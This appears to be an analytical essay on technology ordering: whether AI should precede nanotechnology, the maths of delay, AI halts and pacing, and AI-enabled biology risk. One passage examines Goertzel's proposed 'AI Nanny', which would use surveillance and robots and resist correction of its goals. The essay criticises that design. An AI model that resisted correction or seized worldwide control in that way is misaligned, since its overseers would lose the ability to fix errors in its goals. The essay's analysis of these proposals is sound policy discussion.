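If a takeoff could be over within months, people would have little time to fix an unsafe AI. They may have more influence before the takeoff starts, by affecting the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Around 2001, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued that AI should come before nanotechnology. Their reason would hold even if AI were the riskier of the two. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop AI development.

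### The case for AI first

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. A Friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnology and take over political decisions that people keep getting wrong out of personal bias. But a world that had learned to handle nanotechnology safely would still not know how to give an AI good goals. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point".

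Yudkowsky thought the most powerful kind of Friendly AI might remove the danger entirely by becoming what he called a "Sysop", a sort of operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled, but if somebody tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would block them. It would also stop anyone from releasing a replicator. Yudkowsky was guessing at what a Friendly AI would choose to do, and did not want programmers to build the Sysop in.

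Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, also recommended developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued that a superintelligence could advise people on policy and would speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. He wrote that getting nanotechnology first "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence", which people would have to face at some point whatever they did.

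Nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous by supplying it with nanocomputers. Yudkowsky remarked in a footnote that a roughly human-level AI plus a nanocomputer equals a superintelligence.

He expected people to resist this reasoning because it means accepting one terrible risk to reduce another. Someone who finds all such risks equally unacceptable might reject a plan with a definite 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding danger entirely and a 95 per cent chance of ending in a 90 per cent risk. The total risk of the second plan is 85.5 per cent.

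### The argument in numbers

The following example uses invented figures. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a disaster and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does, if people face each without help from the other. Success with AI cuts the later risk from nanotechnology by a share *dA*, and success with nanotechnology cuts the later risk from AI by a share *dN*. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is

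(1 − *a*) × (1 − *n*(1 − *dA*)).

If nanotechnology comes first, it is

(1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*(1 − *dN*)).

Dividing both by (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*) shows that AI first is better when

*dA* × *n*/(1 − *n*) > *dN* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that safe AI would remove 90 per cent of the risk from nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would remove only 5 per cent of the risk from AI. Humanity then has a 49.5 per cent chance of surviving if AI comes first and a 47.3 per cent chance if nanotechnology does, so AI should come first even though it is five times as likely to cause a disaster.

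But this assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If safety researchers used the extra time to cut *a* from 50 to 30 per cent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would rise to 64.4 per cent. Even a cut to 47 per cent would make nanotechnology first the safer order.

The next table keeps the other figures the same and changes the danger from nanotechnology.

| Risk from nanotechnology | Survival with AI first | Nanotechnology first, AI risk still 50% | Nanotechnology first, AI risk cut to 30% |
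|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 36.8% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 46.5% | 15.8% | 21.5% |

If nanotechnology has a 70 per cent chance of killing everyone, AI should come first even if a delay would make it perfectly safe, because there is only a 30 per cent chance that anyone would survive to benefit. If the risk from nanotechnology is 1 per cent, AI should come second even if the delay makes it no safer. If the delay would cut the AI risk to 30 per cent, the two orders are equally good when the risk from nanotechnology is about 32 per cent.

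The original argument compares two successful outcomes but leaves out how the order of the technologies affects the chance of success. Hurrying to be first could raise *a*, and the table does not include this effect. The example also assumes that both technologies will arrive and that people can choose which comes first.

### What a delay would do

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that waiting would not make AI safer. As computers improve, people need less skill to build an AI because computing power can substitute for understanding, but making the AI Friendly takes as much understanding as before. He thought that if one computer had a thousand times the power of a human brain, somebody might create an AI by accident. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers first became powerful enough for it.

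He was largely right that computing power could substitute for understanding. But he had less reason to be pessimistic about understanding, which people can gain with time. Safety researchers had no advanced systems to study in 2001, but in 2026 they can examine systems that cheat and try to hide it. A year's delay now might therefore teach them much more than one would have in 2001.

Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to keep pace with hardware. Bostrom shared the worry about cheap computing power, but his arguments favour slowing the hardware down. *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes from the reading group on his book, lists his reasons for thinking that faster hardware progress is probably bad. It would bring AI sooner, encourage brute-force methods, and leave more spare hardware for a new AI to expand into. It would also help small projects compete, and he expected these to care less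 about safety.

*Superintelligence* also distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the longer people live on a planet with no defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. A step risk comes from a particular change, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and taking longer over the change does not necessarily increase the risk. People should therefore leave a dangerous state quickly but prepare for a dangerous step before taking it.

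If a safe superintelligence would end the state risks, delaying it prolongs those risks but allows more research into making AI safe. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a disaster, and *h* the yearly chance of a disaster from everything else. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if it reduces *a* by more than about *h* × (1 − *a*). If *a* is 50 per cent and *h* is 0.2 per cent, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

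Longer delays can be dangerous. If the risk of a disaster were 0.2 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 6 per cent chance of suffering one during a thirty-year wait, so waiting would be worthwhile if it brought the AI risk below 47 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 45 per cent, and waiting would be worthwhile only if it brought the AI risk down to about 8 per cent.

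Bostrom judged that the state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. The reading-group notes report an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so some barrier, called the Great Filter, must make it extremely rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If the filter lies ahead of us, civilisations at our stage usually fail. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been, so something else probably stops these civilisations, perhaps before they can build superintelligence.

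The barrier may equally lie in our past, since the origin of life could be rare enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. One reader of the notes pointed out that an AI could also destroy its makers without spreading into space. Another thought the known dangers, even combined, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation. Amodei's objection is a reason to be less confident that waiting is safe, but it doesn't include a figure for *h*, which the decision depends on.

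### The forecast of 1999

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that waiting was extremely dangerous. He was nineteen and wrote often to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would soon let people overcome ageing and other human limits. Another member, Den Otter (1999), quoted his forecast in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans, though he hoped that his own project, Elisson, might achieve this by 2006.

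If nearly all of the 70 per cent risk came from nanotechnology and fell in the sixteen years before 2015, the yearly risk would be about 7 per cent. If AI had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a year's delay in building AI would then be worthwhile only if it reduced that chance by almost four percentage points. Safety research on machines that did not yet exist could hardly have achieved that, so on his own figures he was right to hurry.

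In reply to den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) recommended building a superintelligence as fast as possible "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". He reasoned that a superintelligence might turn out to be kind and spare people, which grey goo could not do. The following January, den Otter suggested that without hard data they should assume a 50 per cent chance of AI causing extinction. Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!" Den Otter (2000) explained that he had picked 50 per cent as a less controversial figure for the discussion, and thought the real chance was much higher.

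Yudkowsky argued in the same exchange that uploaded human minds could not come first. He said that uploading a person would take advanced nanotechnology, and that somebody would build nanoweapons before anyone was uploaded. An AI, by contrast, might run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was then planning. In 1999 he had estimated that an uploaded human could not become the first superintelligence before 2025, and more realistically not before 2040.

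Yudkowsky also wrote, in an April 1999 message titled *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, that humanity would eventually reach either the singularity or destruction, and that there were no other "realistic stable states". This is an extreme form of the idea of state risk. A constant yearly risk of disaster, however small, makes disaster almost certain if it lasts long enough. But at 0.2 per cent a year, it takes nearly 350 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so the argument is no reason to hurry within one decade.

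Some members of the list, including Lyle Burkhead, thought the discussion had lost touch with reality. Yudkowsky replied to Burkhead that there was obviously a 1 per cent chance of the Earth being destroyed, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" He added that no mysterious force protects people from their own mistakes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks extinction is impossible, but it doesn't help us choose between 1 per cent and 70 per cent, which lead to opposite policies in the example above.

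*Major Technologies*, a post from January 1999, predicts that the first uses of nanotechnology will be entirely destructive. Such forecasts shaped real plans. *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's outline for building a self-improving AI, set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, as the probable deadline for finishing it before more destructive technologies arrived. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed these predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), understood the danger from nanotechnology to be a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute was founded.

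No nanotechnological war has taken place. The date for AI was also too early, but by much less, since AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Den Otter had complained that Yudkowsky overestimated "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underestimated minds beyond human imagination. He was right about that, although he himself proposed escaping to Mars and delaying the singularity until he could become superintelligent.

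Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with the same name. But the paper's argument about which technology should come first does not depend on his authority, and anyone can repeat it with a lower figure for nanotechnology.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his mistake in his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*. He grew up believing that people who worried about technology were usually wrong, and he planned to build AI as quickly as possible because he looked forward to what it would bring. In 1997 or 1998, other enthusiasts claimed that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, perhaps with unbreakable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945. During this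 debate he first realised that humanity might not survive.

He did not reconsider the plans he had made before he knew this. He decided to "run full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. As he observed in the essay, he had already planned to do that and now had a different reason.

Someone who keeps a plan after losing his original reason for it should check the new reason with particular care, because he may have adopted it to justify what he already wanted to do. A reason adopted that way can still be sound. The weak part of Yudkowsky's new reason was the forecast about nanotechnology, for which he had little evidence.

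The larger change came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI designs and concluded that they would have killed everyone if they had worked. Until then he had compared his project with its rivals and with nanotechnology, but even the best available project could be fatal. He decided not to build anything until he positively knew it was safe. That December he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on raising human intelligence, if anybody would provide at least $100 million a year.

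Yudkowsky still hoped to build a Friendly AI, so he was not yet calling for a stop to AI everywhere. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told him in 2008 that the plan was risky because a small group working on a harder problem than its competitors, with fewer methods allowed, was unlikely to finish first. Legg wanted people to make the first powerful AI as safe as they could, whoever built it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could see what the problem required while worrying about rivals and time.

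Legg was right that other groups would get ahead, but his alternative helps only if partial safety work makes a real difference. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that safety was such a small target that narrowly missing it would be as bad as missing it by miles. If so, a somewhat safer AI is no better than one built carelessly, and a group that cannot win the race has to persuade everyone else to stop.

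By 2023 Yudkowsky had reached that conclusion, and he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares propose a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, and suggest making people smarter as one way to use the time. In 1999 he had wanted to build AI quickly because he feared a different disaster more. He now expects AI to cause the disaster, and sees no other threat urgent enough to justify the risk of building it.

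### Giving a technology up

In 2000, Joy proposed that people relinquish the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. As precedents, he pointed to the United States, which gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and to the treaties that later banned biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult, and wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct.

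Yudkowsky's reply focused on Joy's repeated claim that "we" must give these technologies up. He argued that humanity has never been united enough to make that decision, and that if it were, it could more easily end world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI, computers could keep improving everywhere until rogue states, then small groups and finally a lone programmer could build it. He said that anyone who claimed to be able to halt the progress of computing should first persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

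He allowed that a ban might keep some technologies rare. Public opposition could make human cloning secretive and expensive, for example, and a few secret clones would not change society much. But a ban on AI or self-copying nanomachines has to prevent even the first one from being built. If the ban fails, it may only ensure that the first one belongs to someone who ignored it. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which grew after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, supports this fear.

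Partial relinquishment has a better record than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. The scientists who argued against creating mirror bacteria asked their colleagues to give up one kind of organism, but not the useful mirror-image molecules. It is too early to know whether everyone will comply, but those who do lose very little. AI is harder to give up because the same systems that might become dangerous also earn the most money.

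### Changing the order instead

Bostrom favored what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology they can, but they can still affect the order. For example, governments could fund better detection of new diseases before funding research that makes pathogens easier to design.

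Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", in which people pick the technology they like and try to accelerate it, rather than trying to ban others. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to enforce it, whereas even a few people who support good research can make some difference at once.

It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. The Singularity Institute classed its own AI project as protective in 2000, but by 2002 its founder thought his earlier designs would have been lethal. OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, also gave safety as a reason to build advanced AI themselves. Both companies have published useful safety research, but they have also become strong competitors to each other. Supporting work that does not make AI more capable, such as better computer security, is less likely to backfire.

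Bostrom thought that brain emulations might be safer than AI, but that work towards them could produce brain-like AI first. Even if the work did produce emulations, somebody would probably build a more advanced AI afterwards, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. The second might be easier, because fast and intelligent emulations could manage it. But if each transition had a 30 per cent risk, the total risk would be 51 per cent, slightly worse than a single transition with a 50 per cent risk. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

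### An AI to hold back the others

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a compromise in 2012. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, but not overwhelmingly so. It would use worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots to prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its task, including a stronger AI. It would also help to end disease and poverty. Its builders would give it a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence and require it to hand over control to a better AI within 200 years.

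This approach is attractive because it would protect people from nanotechnology, plagues and one another's AIs before they had to decide what a superintelligence should value. They would have up to two centuries to decide. A machine only slightly cleverer than its builders should also be easier to test than a superintelligence.

But the builders would have to get a lot right before switching it on. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. To do that, it would have to predict and honestly weigh what billions of people want, which is much of the problem the plan is supposed to postpone. Goertzel also wanted it to resist changes to its goals, so if they contained an error, it would use its army of robots to stop people from correcting it.

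Politics might be harder still, because a government that learned of another country's plan to build a machine with worldwide surveillance and its own army would probably see it as an attempt at conquest, whatever the builders intended. The Nanny's advantages over Yudkowsky's Sysop are its expiry date and limited intelligence. It might be a good choice if building it carried, say, a 5 per cent risk of disaster and building a superintelligence carried a 50 per cent risk, but nobody has shown that the difference would be nearly that large.

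### Halting or pacing AI

A halt on AI would give people the time that the Nanny is supposed to provide, but human governments would enforce it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Others want AI development to continue, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised OpenAI would do the same.

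Yudkowsky's 2001 objections apply to some of these proposals more than others. He thought regulation of AI would fail because no court could verify that a system was Friendly. An inspector could check whether a nanomachine encrypted the instructions for copying itself, but not whether programmers had deceived themselves about their AI's goals. A halt avoids this problem because inspectors only have to find large collections of chips and see what people are using them for. That is easier than he expected because today's data centres are huge and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

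A limit on chips would weaken over time, as he had predicted. If software improvements kept doubling training efficiency every four and a half months, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in three years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a halt, but the limit would still have to fall. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting very low and forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

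Enforcing such limits could itself be dangerous. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Such threats would add to *h*. If they raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, a thirty-year halt would carry a total risk of about 14 per cent instead of 6. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone might accept that risk, but someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent would have much less reason to.

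Pacing has a different weakness, which is that competitors can catch up. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that a careful project could slow its AI's improvement only for a short time compared with its lead over less careful projects. Open models are only about four months behind the leading ones, and the leading companies are often closer than that to one another, so a company that slowed down alone could gain a few months at most. If the leading companies slowed down together, they could gain the time it took outsiders to catch up. To gain years, they would need the agreement of governments, including China's.

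Any delay also has a downside for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might live if advanced AI produced better medicine. Bostrom noted that people who care only about those already living have more reason to hurry than people who also count future generations. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once very long lives seem within reach, the same people should become more cautious, because they would lose more in a catastrophe.

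How much a delay would reduce AI risk depends partly on whether safety researchers need new AI systems to study. If they learn mainly by studying each new generation, slower development would be more useful than a complete halt, which would deprive them of new evidence. Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers still cannot explain existing systems, so they have years of work to do before they need a stronger one. That answer is convincing for the first few years of a halt, but less so for the decades that enhanced children would need to grow up and join the research.

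## Whether advanced AI absorbs the other scenarios

People can choose which technology comes first only if the technologies can arrive separately. But a nanofactory that made extremely fast computers might soon lead to AI, and an AI that could do research might lead to new weapons. The stronger these links are, the less sense it makes to count AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology as independent risks.

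### Nanotechnology as a source of computing power

In 1992 Drexler outlined a mechanical computer that would carry out about 10²¹ instructions a second, roughly a thousand times as fast as the best supercomputer of 2022. It would be the size of a sugar cube, not counting the machinery to power and cool it. Nobody has built anything like it, but a working nanofactory could presumably make such computers in large numbers.

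Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one Friendly. He pictured the intelligence that researchers need to build an AI as a line that slowly falls as computers improve. The best AI projects of the day are peaks below the line, and somebody creates an AI when the line touches the highest peak. Nanocomputers would make the line drop suddenly.

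People with computing power to spare might also build the AI by "directed evolution", trying huge numbers of variants and keeping the best performers. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness was harder to achieve that way, so a project that ignored it would finish ahead of those that didn't. He guessed that humanity might survive if ten first-rank projects were competing under these conditions, but not if a hundred were.

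He was writing about computing power from any source, and companies have since used ordinary chips to train powerful systems they don't fully understand. If nanocomputers arrived now, people could use them to run existing methods on a far larger scale, so an AI wouldn't have to be created by accident.

Nanocomputers would also make a halt on AI very hard to enforce, because inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares would let anyone own up to eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Together, those chips perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second. Drexler's computer the size of a sugar cube would be about 100,000 times as fast, and its owner could keep it in a garage. Governments that wanted to stop AI would therefore have to control nanofactories too.

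### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another, either because the second is a step toward the first or because it is an obvious thing to do next. His main example is brain emulation, which may be coupled to neuromorphic AI.

A faithful emulation requires detailed knowledge of one whole brain, but researchers might need only a few general principles to build a neuromorphic AI, such as how a patch of cortex learns from visual input. They could fill in the rest with ordinary engineering. Partial success at understanding the brain might therefore be enough to produce an intelligent machine without copying anyone's values.

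The sceptical 2026 memo on brain emulation includes a schedule for a project run by a superintelligence, in which researchers would have the knowledge most useful for building AI four to eight months before they had an emulation. If human researchers worked alone, the gap might be years or decades.

This coupling is probably weaker than it looked in 2014, since AI companies have made much progress with little help from detailed neuroscience. It would become important again if governments limited the number of chips. Forethought notes that, on some measures, language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. If brain research revealed even part of the reason, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips might take a few hundred. According to the memo, a halt on AI is the situation in which emulation would be worth pursuing, so emulation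 researchers would have to be careful about what they published.

### A century of weapons in a decade

Links from AI to weapons matter sooner than links from weapons to AI because AI is advancing fastest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In their simple model, it would have to roughly double every year to fit a century of progress into a decade. They expect AI research effort to grow at least fivefold a year once it matches human effort, even if companies cannot increase the computing power they use for training.

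They expect dangerous inventions to arrive "in rapid succession" during that decade. Their list includes pathogens that spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, their name for molecular nanotechnology. Drones the size of a large beetle could carry explosives or poison, and a large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth. Such a swarm would do much of what people once feared from nanoweapons, using parts that engineers already understand.

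To illustrate this speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that version, the Americans bomb Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the president's advisers had been forced to decide within a day, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

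When new weapons arrive close together, people can face several at once. Suppose a century brings five new weapons, one every twenty years, and people need five years to develop a defence against each. They spend 25 years of the century facing a weapon they cannot stop, but never face two at once. Now suppose all five arrive within a decade, one every two years, and each defence still takes five years. People are then exposed continuously for thirteen years, and for most of that time they face two or three weapons at once.

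If every undefended weapon carries the same yearly risk, the total risk is about the same in the two cases, because the world is exposed for 25 "weapon-years" in both. The bunched case is worse if governments can handle only one crisis at a time, or if one weapon makes another more tempting to use, but better if AI also shortens the time needed to develop defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would raise the risk of catastrophe in each year and that human decisions would have trouble keeping up, but they don't claim that it is worse overall than slow progress.

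MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some weapons may come before the superintelligence that could defend against them. Biology is the obvious case, because an AI might help somebody make a pathogen long before any AI could run the world's defences. This is their reply to the view that people could leave all these threats to a superintelligence, since an aligned one could design the defences and a misaligned one would take over, so the other weapons would hardly matter. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

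### Attack and defence at different speeds

AI will speed up both attackers and defenders, but not necessarily by the same amount. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare hacking with biology. A hacker's AI can find a flaw in a program within minutes, and a defender's AI might find and repair it just as fast, since both work almost entirely on computers. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

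The Covid-19 pandemic shows how little faster design might help. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, and about half of the world's people had been fully vaccinated with one vaccine or another by the end of 2021.

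Physical work slows attackers too, because they must obtain materials, make the pathogen and test it. But they only have to succeed once, on a small scale, while defenders need billions of doses.

The imbalance is greatest if the defenders wait for the attack. Forethought recommends lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems to detect and track new pathogens. None of these requires knowing the pathogen in advance, so factories could make the equipment years ahead at an ordinary pace. The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that developers could release models that are good at biology before they have adequate safeguards against misuse.

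### What AI does for beginners in a laboratory

To make pandemics more likely, AI has to help people do laboratory work, not only answer questions about biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

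The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Participants had to find their own instructions and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

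Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through each task. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and the wrong reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

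The main result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or somewhat lowered the success rate, but it is unlikely to have tripled it.

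This was less help than biologists and forecasters with strong track records had expected. They had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would finish. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He added that the trial might underestimate what AI can do in the real world, since many people take time to learn to use it well. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

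The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Even the few who finished might therefore not have been able to make a dangerous virus on their own.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The completed trial's upper estimate was well below that, at a 2.62-fold benefit, but it applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger 2026 models.

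### Experts, computers and robots

AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI models working alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

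These results are consistent if beginners are held back by a lack of manual skill and judgement. In that case, AI would be more dangerous when it works with people who already have laboratory skills, or with machines that don't require those skills. The Hong trial tested neither case. The METR post acknowledges that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

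Robots have begun to do some of the physical work. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe tests in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote instructions for a robot that moves liquids, and the robot assembled DNA with the intended sequences. Another system used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. Growing cells was one of the core tasks in the Hong trial, and nearly half of the people without AI failed at it.

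AI has also designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers started from a small, well-studied virus of this type, and 16 of the AI's designs worked. However, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, there is no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed that it worked. To cause a pandemic, such a pathogen would have to copy itself, spread between people and get past their immune systems.

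In a reply to the Hong trial, cited in the same review, a critic argues that people overstate how much laboratory work depends on skills that can't be written down. The critic showed that current models can give accurate guidance for making a known virus. That is a serious warning about how good the instructions have become, but the trial was designed to test whether people can follow instructions, and a beginner may still fail with accurate ones. The critic's argument applies more strongly to trained biologists, who need less help with the practical work.

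### Whether experiments keep biology and nanotechnology slow

Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and supplies. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of trial and error, each with a month of thinking and a month in the laboratory, for a total of 40 months. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 20 months. If it also chose its experiments so well that ten rounds were enough, the project would take ten months. That fourfold gain is a large speedup, but still far slower than software could improve. More thinking would help only if it further reduced the number of rounds or led to faster experiments.

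MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, among other things, that slow fields do not set the average pace, so a century of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and biology done by simulation. This supports their forecast about progress in general, but it doesn't help predict when nanofactories will arrive, because mathematics could advance by a century before chemists build their first assembler.

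A better reply is that AI researchers could use each experiment far more efficiently. They could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the rest. High profits would encourage people to build more laboratories and run more experiments in parallel, at first with human workers and later with robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the remaining delays by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times as much research effort as their model implies. But they don't derive this figure from evidence, and extra effort would not shorten an experiment that has to run for a year.

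The delays would probably hold back nanotechnology more than biology. Biologists can already buy DNA, cells and equipment, so an AI could start using them at once. Anyone building a nanofactory must first invent most of the tools, and may need each generation of tools to make the next. If there were ten generations and each took six months, even an AI that never made a mistake would need five years.

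Biology might offer a quicker route. Forethought describes how biologists might learn to engineer the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, and then make increasingly unnatural life forms. Atomically precise manufacturing could in turn produce mirror bacteria. It would then be hard to distinguish a nanotechnological disaster from a biological one, and AI could be advancing both technologies in the same laboratories.

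Supply chains would also matter less if robots could build factories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might then double every few years or even months, and point to living things as proof that faster doubling is possible. They expect a fairly gradual start, however, because humans would have to build the first robots.

### What remains if AI is delayed

A long delay to AI would also delay nanotechnology, because the main reason to expect an assembler soon is that AI might invent one. If governments halted AI for thirty years, they would still have to watch for nanocomputers that could break the halt, but grey goo and nanoweapons would be unlikely to arrive much before the halt ended. The nanotechnological disaster that Yudkowsky feared in 1999 is now mainly a possible consequence of advanced AI.

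Brain emulation could continue during a halt, as could genetic enhancement. Neither is likely to cause a sudden disaster while computing power is limited.

Engineered pandemics remain a separate threat because they could happen without AI, although AI could make them more likely. Governments ran biological weapons programmes long before useful AI existed, and a laboratory could already release a dangerous pathogen by accident.

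A halt would also leave biologists with the AI tools they already have. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Anyone could keep a copy of these, and a government cannot recall a program that thousands of people have downloaded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not be enough either. Developers of one genome model excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers restored some of that knowledge with further training, although the resulting model had only modest abilities.

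Mirror life would become a greater concern the longer the delay lasted. A thirty-year halt would cover the whole period in which two of the scientists who warned against it thought mirror bacteria might become possible. Researchers could make the bacteria with ordinary biology, so governments would need a separate agreement not to do so.

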